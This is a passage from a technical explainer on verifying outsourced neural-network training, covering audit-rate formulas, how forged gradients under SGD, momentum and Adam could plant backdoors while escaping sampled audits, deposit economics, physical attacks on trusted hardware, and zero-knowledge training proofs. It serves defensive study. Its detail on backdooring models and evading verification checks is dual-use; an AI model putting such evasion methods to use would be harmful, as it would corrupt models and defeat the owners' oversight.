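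An example in the 2020 preprint shows how easily a corruption rate can be mistaken for a number of steps. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts "five steps out of a hundred thousand" and say that a detection probability above 0.999 requires an audit rate of about 0.1. If the run had 100,000 steps and five were corrupt, auditing at that rate would catch the attacker only 41% of the time. The theorem would require about 138,000 checks, more than there are steps.

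The example works only if the run has about 1.38 million steps, of which about 69 are corrupt. The chart behind it covers runs of that size, since 200 passes through a million examples take about 1.6 million steps with batches of 128. The published version instead uses 70 corrupted steps in a million, for which the audit formula gives a rate of 0.094, close to the paper's 0.1.

### Using clipping to raise the number of corrupted steps

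GINN's TEE clips every gradient, including those it doesn't check, so that an attacker has to spread a large change over many steps instead of replacing the model in one.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and clipping keeps each number in the gradient between −0.0005 and 0.0005, as in some of GINN's tests. Under plain SGD, a weight can then move by at most 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005 per step. Moving it by 0.01 takes at least 200 corrupted steps, so auditing 3.4% of steps gives a 0.999 probability of detection.

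This calculation comes from the update rule, not from an experiment. The shift of 0.01 is only an illustration, and a backdoor might need less. Clipping limits each weight separately, but the attacker can move all of them in the same step. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of about 1, changing each of its weights by 0.00005 can change its total by 0.05. Over 200 steps, the total could change by 10.

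The attacker also prevents the honest update at each corrupted step. If that update would have moved the weight by 0.00005 in the opposite direction, the corrupted step makes a difference of 0.0001. In the worst case, 100 corrupted steps are then enough to put the weight 0.01 away from its honest value, and the audit rate has to be 6.7%. Later honest steps may undo the change or add to it.

The type of clipping also matters. Many programs that train language models limit the length of the whole gradient, often to 1. An attacker can then concentrate the whole gradient on a single weight and move it by 0.1 in one step if the learning rate is 0.1. This kind of clipping prevents a large change to all the weights at once, but still allows a large change to a few.

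Momentum increases the effect of each forged gradient, because the optimizer keeps applying part of it in later steps. With b at 0.9, the contributions add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so each corrupted step can eventually move the weight by 0.0005 instead of 0.00005. About 20 corrupted steps are then enough to shift the weight by 0.01, and the required audit rate rises from 3.4% to 29%.

Some of this movement happens after the attack has stopped. If the attacker corrupts 20 steps in a row, the weight has moved only about 0.006 by the last of them, and it moves the rest of the way during the honest steps that follow. An attacker who waits until the end of the run needs about 29 corrupted steps, for which the audit rate is 21%. Some programs multiply each new gradient by 1 − b before adding it to the running total, which removes the attacker's advantage.

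### Why clipping before Adam gives no such bound

Clipping makes a forged gradient smaller, but Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which can cancel the reduction. As shown earlier, a forged gradient much larger than all the previous ones moves a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, whatever its exact size.

A clipped gradient can still do this if a weight's honest gradients are almost zero, perhaps because the weight belongs to a rare word. One forged gradient then moves that weight just as far with a clipping limit of 0.00005 as with the earlier limit of 0.0005.

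The weight keeps moving over the next few dozen steps, because Adam's average of the gradients shrinks by only a tenth at each step and its average of the squares hardly changes. In total, the weight moves by about 32 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one forged gradient moves it by 0.0032, and about five, spaced well apart, move it by 0.01. The audit rate for five corrupted steps is 75%. Under plain SGD, with the same learning rate and clipping limit, the attacker would need 200,000 corrupted steps.

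A forged gradient can also nearly stop honest gradients from moving a weight. Suppose the honest gradient for a weight stays at 0.0000005, a thousandth of the clipping limit. Adam would normally move the weight by the learning rate at every step. One forged gradient at the limit raises Adam's running average of squared gradients so much that honest gradients then move the weight by only about 3% of the usual amount. Over the next hundred steps, they move it almost 0.01 less than they otherwise would have. The attacker can't choose where the weight ends up this way, but needs to corrupt only one step.

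These figures also come from the update rule, and they describe weights with very small honest gradients. A forged gradient has less effect where honest gradients are large. An owner who uses Adam still can't rely on the bound for plain SGD. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of each forged gradient, but tightening the clipping limit may not.

Capping the update after Adam calculates it would limit how far a weight can move in any one step. But the forged gradient would still corrupt Adam's running averages, which would affect later steps even if the provider computed those honestly. To set the audit rate, the owner has to estimate the total effect of a forged gradient over the rest of the run.

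### GINN's backdoor experiments

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured how many corrupted steps a backdoor took in practice. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The simulated attacker trained honestly until 20%, 50% or 90% of the way through the run. It then added images to each batch that contained a trigger and were labelled with the class it wanted. It returned to honest training once the backdoor worked well enough, and resumed the attack if the backdoor faded.

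The researchers trained more than 600 models and kept the 267 that did well on both normal images and images with the trigger. All 267 had at least 85% success with the trigger, and their accuracy on normal images was at least 95% for MNIST and GTSRB and 90% for CIFAR-10. For each model, the researchers calculated the audit rate that would let the attacker escape at most once in 1,000 attempts. The chart scales for these rates run to about 4% for MNIST, 6% for GTSRB and 20% for CIFAR-10. By the audit formula, a rate of 20% corresponds to an attack with about 31 corrupted steps.

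Of the six triggers, a large pattern in several colours needed the fewest corrupted steps on all three datasets. A small pattern in two corners was less effective. The other four changed the colours of the whole image, for example with an Instagram filter. The network took a long time to learn these because images looked similar with and without them.

The attack's success also depended on when it began. An attack that began too early often faded as the model kept learning, so the attacker had to repeat it. If the attack began too late, the lower learning rate limited how far each corrupted step could move the weights. The best time was usually after the model had learned the normal task but while the learning rate was still high. On MNIST, which networks learn quickly, early attacks did best. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed.

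Filling more than half of each batch with poisoned images worked well on all three datasets. Going above 90% could harm the model's performance on both normal and poisoned images.

The ImageNet tests retrained about half the weights of an image classifier, with poisoned images making up half of each attacked batch. The attacker tried to make the classifier assign images from either 10 or 50 of the 1,000 classes to a single target class.

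| Source classes | Clipping limit | Corrupted steps | Audit rate for 0.999 detection | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 2 | 280 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2,540 | 0.27% | 57% |
| 50 | 5 or 2 | 181 | 3.8% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 1,380 | 0.5% | 57% |

The attack took the same number of steps with a clipping limit of 5 as with a limit of 2, so neither limit seems to have restricted it. Only the limit of 0.0005 made a clear difference, but it came with a large loss of accuracy, and honest training also did worse at that limit. Without clipping, training was unstable and accuracy reached only about 1%, so some clipping was useful even without an attacker.

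Clipping reduced performance much less on CIFAR-10. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained 30 models without an attack, using two learning rates and clipping limits of 0.001 or 0.0005, or no clipping. The clipped models performed about as well as the unclipped ones at a learning rate of 0.1, but worse at 0.01. A higher learning rate therefore makes up for tight clipping, but it also lets each forged gradient move the weights further. Under plain SGD, how far an attacker can move the weights depends on the learning rate multiplied by the clipping limit, so an owner who tightens the limit tenfold and raises the learning rate tenfold gains no protection.

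### Poisoned batches are not the worst case

Under GINN's threat model, the GPU can return any gradient, but the attacker in these experiments used only the gradients of poisoned batches. An attacker with full control could train a backdoored copy of the model separately. At each corrupted step, it could report the largest permitted gradient that pushes each weight toward its value in the copy.

The difference is greatest with loose clipping. In the ImageNet tests, the learning rate was 0.05 when the attack began, so a clipping limit of 2 would let one forged gradient move each weight by up to 0.1. Weights in such layers are typically a few hundredths in size, so one step would probably be enough to replace them. Auditing 2.4% of steps would miss that step almost 98% of the time.

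Tight clipping gives better protection, but the published audit rate could still be too low. With a limit of 0.0005, plain SGD can move a weight by 0.000025 per step. If a shift of 0.01 were enough for a backdoor, the attacker would need 400 corrupted steps instead of 2,540. At the published audit rate of 0.27%, the chance of catching the attack would fall from 99.9% to about 66%. Momentum would lower it further.

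Ge and colleagues tested forged gradients in a similar system for private training. Their attackers steered the private model towards a more accurate one, choosing the target in three ways. With fewer than 50 malicious steps, the attackers gained little or no accuracy. The researchers also found no additional leakage about who was in the training data. Fifty steps were 0.33% to 0.89% of the language-model runs and 1% of the CIFAR-10 run. By the audit formula, a 0.999 probability of catching at least one of 50 corrupted steps requires auditing 13% of all steps.

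Ge and colleagues present the threshold of 50 as specific to the attacks they tried. A backdoor may need fewer steps than an attack meant to improve accuracy, because it only has to change the model's answers to a few inputs rather than improve them in general. Their system slowed private training by 4.4% to 14.9%, so a fairly high audit rate need not add much training time.

Their system also records how much of the numerical tolerance the provider uses. A difference that is too large fails at once, while smaller ones count towards a limit for the whole run. This makes it harder for an attacker to stay just inside the tolerance at every step. The audit formula doesn't cover that attack because it counts only steps that a replay would reject.

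### Intervals and the cost of replaying them

In OVIG, Su and colleagues audit intervals instead of single steps. The k in the formula is then the number of corrupted intervals, and an attacker can put all its corrupted steps into one interval. The table shows OVIG's published costs alongside the chance of catching an attacker who corrupts 200 steps in a row. The costs are for a run of a million steps in which a committee of five audits 5% of the intervals.

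| Steps per interval | Computation compared with unverified training | Corrupted intervals | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 times | 200 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 1.29 times | 2 | 9.75% |
| 500 | 1.17 times | 1 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1.14 times | 1 | 5% |

The detection figures come from the audit formula, on the assumption that the attacker fits its 200 steps into as few intervals as possible. With one-step intervals, the provider has to commit to a checkpoint at every step, and the committee has to load and authenticate 50,000 intervals. Longer intervals avoid most of this work but lose most of the protection against a concentrated attack.

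The table also assumes that the attacker can't make the whole change in one step. OVIG has no trusted party that clips each gradient, so its provider could overwrite the weights during a single step. A 5% audit would then catch the change only 5% of the time, even with intervals of one step.

With 2,000-step intervals, total computation rises from 1.03 times that of unverified training at a 1% audit to 1.42 times at 15%. At that rate, a full audit by the committee of five would bring the total to about 3.8 times. A single verifier would add much less, and could replay the insurer's whole run for roughly the price of a second run. This would be sensible if the insurer uses Adam or leaves the clipping to the provider.

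A verifier who starts from a checkpoint and replays up to a chosen step also checks the steps in between. If there is a checkpoint every ten steps and the third step after one of them is corrupt, the verifier will find the corruption by choosing any step from the third to the tenth. Xia and colleagues therefore count the steps whose selection would lead to a rejection, here eight. With 10 choices from a run of 200 steps, the chance of detection is 34%, compared with 5% if only choosing the corrupt step itself would expose it. But an attacker who knows where the checkpoints are can corrupt the last step before one, so that only one choice exposes it.

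### Choosing suspicious steps

A verifier could concentrate on steps that look unusual instead of choosing steps evenly. ReplayAudit ranks steps by the change in the reported loss and the size of the weight update. It draws some of its checks from the highest-ranked steps and the rest from the whole run. The provider must commit to the reported values before the draw, but it could have made them up.

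Xia and colleagues tested the ranking on runs of 200 steps with a language model of 7 billion weights. The highest-ranked group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. They then set the number of checks so that the verifier had at least a 90% chance of choosing an altered step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. Compared with even sampling, the ranking reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the skipped updates all fell outside the highest-ranked group, the audit took 38% longer. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real verifier would not have.

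An attacker who knows the ranking rule can try to keep its corrupted steps out of the highest-ranked group. If the verifier uses half of a 6.7% audit on that group, the sampling rate for the other steps falls to about 3.3%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 corrupted steps falls from 99.9% to about 97%. The verifier can avoid this loss by sampling all steps evenly at the full rate from the formula and also auditing the highest-ranked steps.

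The verifier can also choose which part of each step to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering some layers and some steps, and estimates the smallest number of blocks that each attack must alter. Skipping training steps alters blocks throughout the network, so random checks catch it easily. Poisoned data alters fewer blocks, all at the network's input. Checking only the inputs therefore catches poisoning more often than checking blocks at random, and takes less computation.

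### How large a deposit has to be

OVIG accepts a low detection probability because the provider stands to lose a deposit. Let R be the provider's fee, L the amount it loses if it fails the audit, S the computing cost it saves by cheating and V any outside gain from a corrupted model. As before, P is the probability of catching a cheat and h the probability of rejecting an honest run. Su and colleagues show that cheating pays less than honest work, on average, if

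L > [S + (1 − P)V] / (P − h) − R

Suppose the provider would gain 1 million dollars from a backdoor and save no computation. With a detection probability of 5% and a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the formula gives 950,000 / 0.045, or about 21.1 million dollars, less the fee. The next table repeats the calculation for higher detection probabilities.

| Detection probability | Deposit needed, before subtracting the fee |
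|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 million dollars |
| 20% | 4.1 million dollars |
| 50% | 1.0 million dollars |
| 90% | 112,000 dollars |
| 99.9% | 1,000 dollars |

The deposit is also sensitive to false rejections when detection is low. If the false rejection rate were 1.4% instead of 0.5%, the first figure would rise to about 26 million dollars. If honest and dishonest providers failed equally often, no deposit would be large enough.

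OVIG's published deposits are far smaller. For 2,000-step intervals, they are about $2,436 at a 1% audit, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. All of them are close to $24.34 divided by the audit fraction, plus the committee's costs. The example run would take about 33 hours on one GPU at roughly $0.70 an hour, so $24 is about the cost of the whole run. The deposits therefore seem to cover only saved computation, with no allowance for outside gain or false rejections.

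These figures are probably larger than necessary for a provider that only wants to save money. It would have to skip all the training to save the whole 24 dollars, and an audit of 25 intervals would almost certainly catch it. Skipping one interval out of 500 would save about five cents. But a provider with a million dollars to gain from a backdoor could corrupt one interval, escape 95% of the time and lose only 493 dollars if caught.

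*OPFL* (2026), a scheme for checking organisations that train a model together, shows how much the result depends on the assumed attack. It considers a participant that skips its work in all 100 rounds of training, and assumes a 1% false rejection rate. Lowering the audit rate from 10% to 5% hardly changes the deposit needed to deter cheating, because the chance of detection stays above 99%. At an audit rate of 1%, detection falls to 63% and the deposit rises to 1.59 times its level at 10%. If the participant skipped only one round, a 1% audit rate would catch it 1% of the time. No deposit would deter it then, because the scheme rejects honest work just as often.

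All these calculations assume that the verifier carries out the audits. Paid verifiers have little reason to check when cheating is rare. *opML* (2024), which describes a similar scheme for running machine learning on a blockchain, proves that there is no stable outcome in which the provider never cheats and the verifier always checks. An owner who has calculated an audit rate of 6.7% therefore also needs evidence that the verifier replayed that share of the steps.

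## Choosing what performs the check and what it must trust

Auditing 6.7% of the steps protects the owner only if the provider can't interfere with whatever replays them. The insurer could hire an outside verifier, such as OVIG's committee, but would have to trust that verifier and show it the letters. Other methods produce the evidence on the provider's own machines, so the owner has to trust a processor, a GPU, a mathematical proof or a scrambled program.

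### Recomputing steps in a CPU enclave

An *enclave* is a TEE that protects one program on an ordinary processor. GINN uses one to clip the GPU's gradients and update the weights. After each step, the enclave saves a copy of the weights outside its protected memory. Each copy has an authentication code that depends on a secret key and the step number, so an attacker can't alter a copy or substitute one from another step without detection.

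To check step 1,204, the enclave loads the weights from the end of step 1,203, regenerates the batch and dropout masks from its own seeds, and repeats the forward and backward passes. It then compares its gradients with the GPU's. The GPU continues training during the check.

Enclaves are much slower than GPUs. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained ResNet34, an image classifier, at about 60 images per second on a GPU and about 1.5 inside an enclave. At those speeds, the enclave can keep up with the GPU only if it checks at most one training step in 40.

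Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a product without recomputing it. The method is named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, who described it in the 1970s. Suppose the GPU has to multiply these two matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the GPU reports C = [19 22; 43 51]. The enclave picks a random vector r, say (1, 1), and computes

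B·r = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A·(B·r) = (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15) = (41, 93)

C·r = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The last two results always match when C is correct, so the mismatch shows the enclave that C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), the enclave would have missed the error because both results would be (19, 43). If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check misses this error half the time. Repeating the check ten times with new vectors lowers the chance of missing it to about 1 in 1,000, as does a single check that draws each entry from 1,000 possible values.

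For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes eight. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications and computing the product takes a billion. However, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the two results differ slightly even when the GPU computes correctly, so the enclave must again accept differences within a tolerance.

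The table shows how many ImageNet images per second the enclave processed with each method.

| Network | Full recomputation | With Freivalds' check | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 2.2 times |
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 2.1 times |
| ResNet152 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 1.2 times |
| ResNet34 | 1.43 | 1.79 | 1.25 times |

The gains are far below the 300-fold saving in the example, partly because the enclave still does everything except the matrix products. It also has to load the GPU's results into about 92 megabytes of protected memory. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the overall gain was 3% to 41%, and the forward pass became slower.

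Asvadishirehjini and colleagues say GINN is 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely in the enclave, but most owners would compare it with an unprotected GPU. The enclave processes 1.79 images per second, so at an audit rate of 6.7% it can keep up with about 27 images per second of training, less than half the GPU's speed. At the 2.4% rate from the ImageNet backdoor tests, it could keep up with the GPU. These tests used a workstation graphics card, and the enclave would find it much harder to keep up with a modern training GPU.

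### Training inside protected hardware

Newer hardware can protect the whole training job, so the owner doesn't need to check a sample of training steps. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, and Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU.

Before sending its letters, the insurer would receive signed reports with hashes of the software in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU. It would check that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the hashes match the versions it expects. As long as the signing keys are still secret, passing both checks proves that genuine chips started the expected software with protection switched on.

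A matching program hash doesn't prove that the software does what the insurer wants. If the training program reads its learning rate from a file the provider controls, the provider can change the rate without changing the hash. The insurer should therefore build the hashes of its data, starting weights and settings into the program, and have the program sign a hash of the final weights.

The slowdown depends mainly on how much data moves between the processor and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt that data. A batch of 32 letters takes up well under a megabyte, so a job that keeps its weights and optimizer state on the GPU has little to encrypt. A job that updates a billion weights in main memory could move several gigabytes at every step. Traffic between GPUs may also need encryption. The insurer can measure the slowdown by timing 50 steps with protection on and 50 with it off.

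Attestation also doesn't tell the owner where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the client verify a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. An insurer that chose a provider for its well-guarded data centre might therefore be sending its letters to a machine somewhere else.

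### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers have published several physical attacks on this hardware since 2025. In TEE.fail, from October 2025, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the parts cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. They then used these keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI jobs outside any TEE. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks earlier.

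TEE.fail works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

A newer attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), uses a small circuit board to drop selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The encryption doesn't detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly. The researchers used the attack to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, but its effect on AMD's system was more limited.

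In a training job, an attacker who suppressed writes might make the program reuse old weights or an old batch. Current server versions of SGX have the same weakness. GINN's experiments used an older version that checks whether memory is current but protects far less memory.

The DDRop device costs under 200 dollars, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A simple software patch can't fix the problem. Intel and AMD both said the attack falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

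This is a serious problem for the insurer, because its provider owns the servers and can open them whenever it likes. *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as promising users correct computation on machines they don't control. The manufacturers promise less than that, because they exclude attacks that use physical access, which every cloud provider has. An attacker who extracts a signing key could also use it to vouch for other customers' jobs, and so spread the cost of one attack over many targets.

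The manufacturers do accept responsibility for defending against software attacks by the provider. *Fabricked*, an attack ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and change an AMD-protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD's threat model already treated the motherboard firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, and the company issued firmware updates. An owner should therefore specify the oldest firmware version it will accept.

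Protected hardware with up-to-date firmware is a reasonable defence against an outside intruder or an administrator who can't enter the data centre. It's much weaker against the provider or a technician who services the machines. A contract could require seals and camera records, but the provider would usually supply them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof works no matter who owns the machine. The provider expresses the training as a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers in them, including every weight, gradient and intermediate value. It then proves that the numbers satisfy the equations, without revealing the private numbers.

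Many systems check matrix products with *sumcheck*, which also relies on random challenges. Suppose the provider claims that 1,024 terms add up to a certain total. In each of ten rounds, the verifier sends a random number, the provider answers, and the number of terms left to check halves. A provider that starts with a false total has to keep giving false answers and will almost certainly fail when the verifier checks the single value left at the end. For functions such as exponentials, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

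*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing protocols prove the entire training process, starting from the data and a random seed. The owner therefore doesn't need to choose an audit rate. But the proof covers only what its equations describe, so if they leave out gradient clipping, the provider can skip it and still produce a valid proof.

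*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. It combines the proofs for different layers and steps, so the provider doesn't have to construct them in training order. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system designed to let a party prove that it trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset, with short proofs that are quick to check.

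The fine-tuning system that Akgül and colleagues published in October 2025 can also hide which examples were in each batch. The insurer could then let an outside party verify the training without seeing any letters, although the provider would still see them. The proof fails if the provider skips or reorders updates, or uses an example outside the committed dataset.

Even this proof accepts results within a set margin of error. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Akgül and colleagues round every value to a fixed number of binary digits and approximate some functions. They recommend 12 to 16 binary digits after the point, and up to 20 for larger models. With 12 digits, small updates can be lost to rounding, as they can with weights kept in FP16. An owner has to check whether the precision suits the learning rate and how much an attacker could do within the margin.

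Proving is still very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives figures for VeriLoRA, another system for proving LoRA fine-tuning. On models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the insurer's steps took as long to prove, all 1,875 would take 2.6 to 5.4 days, for a job that would otherwise finish in minutes. Akgül and colleagues report much shorter proving times but not the size of their model, so the two systems can't be compared fairly.

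Proof systems are slow partly because their numbers can be 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one VeriLoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

### The claim that frontier training can be verified

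Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that redesigned proofs could work for the largest AI models. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%. They mainly want to help governments check AI developers, but outsourced training poses a similar problem because the party running the machines may lie about the training.

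In this design, the machines hash selected values from every layer at each step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a record of training that never happened. An auditor later picks a step. The trainer reruns it to recover the detailed values, then proves that they match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen results follow from their inputs. Unlike earlier systems, this one would check the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic.

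The method saves work by sampling, so it doesn't prove that every number is correct. Peigné and colleagues check 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a matrix product, which practically guarantees detection if at least 1% of the entries are wrong. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the check misses the error about 63% of the time. If a single entry among 10 million is wrong, and the auditor has picked the right step, the check finds the error about once in 2,200 attempts.

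The proposal also relies on several assumptions:

- Training must give exactly the same result every time. On a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs, the settings for this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. When GPUs share the work on each matrix, current settings can lose 64% to 89% of the communication bandwidth, so the design needs new software.
- The auditor must be able to install devices on the network or trust network cards that attest to their own software. These devices see only traffic between machines, so they would record nothing if the insurer's job ran on one machine.
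- The design covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every input. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights at a time, which are both common in frontier AI.

Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. But they credit VeriLoRA with proving the backward pass for much larger models, so they presumably mean a proof of the original floating-point calculation. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

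The paper makes a plausible case for further research, but its title is too confident for a system that nobody has built. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies risks from advanced AI, is more cautious. It favors rerunning samples of the work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

### Signed training records

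Witnesses requires much less computation because it records only a compact fingerprint of the weights, called a *sketch*, for each update and replays only about 1% of the updates. Recording all the weights every time would be too slow.

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.50 and 0.20, and the sketch multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, giving 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. If an attacker raises the first weight to 0.58, the sketch becomes 0.508. To keep it at 0.46, the attacker must also lower the second weight to 0.14. With several randomly chosen sets of multipliers, the attacker has to coordinate changes to more weights. If the sketch keeps ten numbers for each row of a weight matrix, an attacker who changes a row must alter at least 11 of its weights to keep all ten numbers the same.

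Each record contains a hash of the batch, plus a sketch of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state from before and after the update. The "after" values must match the "before" values in the next record. Once the record is fixed, a random draw determines whether to replay the update. For the insurer, a 1% replay rate would mean replaying about 19 updates. A replay compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

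Liu and Sharma also tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responded to certain short texts while preserving its normal behaviour and its sketch. The check detected every altered model they reported. The closer the attacker kept the sketch to the original, the harder it was to change the chosen responses without affecting normal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only a few attack methods on one small model.

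The overheads given earlier, at most 19% in time and 11% in memory, come from training on two GPUs, where much of the copying happens while the GPUs exchange data. A single-GPU job has no such exchanges, so it may slow down more.

The weakest part is the scrambled program that signs the records. It runs on the trainer's own machine, yet the trainer must not be able to extract or alter it. A long-lived key authenticates the start of each run. If a provider extracted that key, it could probably sign false records for any number of customers without attacking the sketches. A provider with full control of its machines would have plenty of time to try. In their main experiments, Liu and Sharma attack the data, the weights and the sketch, but not the scrambled program.

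The formal proof uses a stronger arrangement in which the program proves its own execution, but this would be slower. An owner could instead run the signing program in a TEE, although the provider might then attack the TEE physically.

### Matching the checker to the attacker

None of these options gives the insurer cheap protection against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware. The insurer could instead replay the training on a protected GPU owned by another company. The original provider would have no physical access to that machine, and the other company couldn't easily read the letters. The insurer would still have to trust that the two companies weren't working together.

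The table shows how well each checker would do against different attackers, assuming that the declared procedure is complete and the sampled checks run at low rates.

| Attacker | CPU enclave (GINN) | Protected GPU | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Signed records (Witnesses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that skips many steps | Catches it, unless the provider breaks the enclave | Stops it, unless the provider attacks the hardware | Stops it | Catches it, unless the provider extracts the signing key |
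| Provider that corrupts one step | Usually misses it, but clipping may limit the damage | Stops it, unless the provider attacks the hardware | Stops it, except for changes within the tolerance | Usually misses it |
| Administrator or intruder without physical access | Catches long attacks and usually misses short ones | Stops it if the firmware is secure | Stops it, except for changes within the tolerance | Uncertain, since the design assumes an attacker with only a user's rights |
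| Technician with physical access | May fail on current servers | Can fail | Stops it, except for changes within the tolerance | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Contractor who poisons the data beforehand | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
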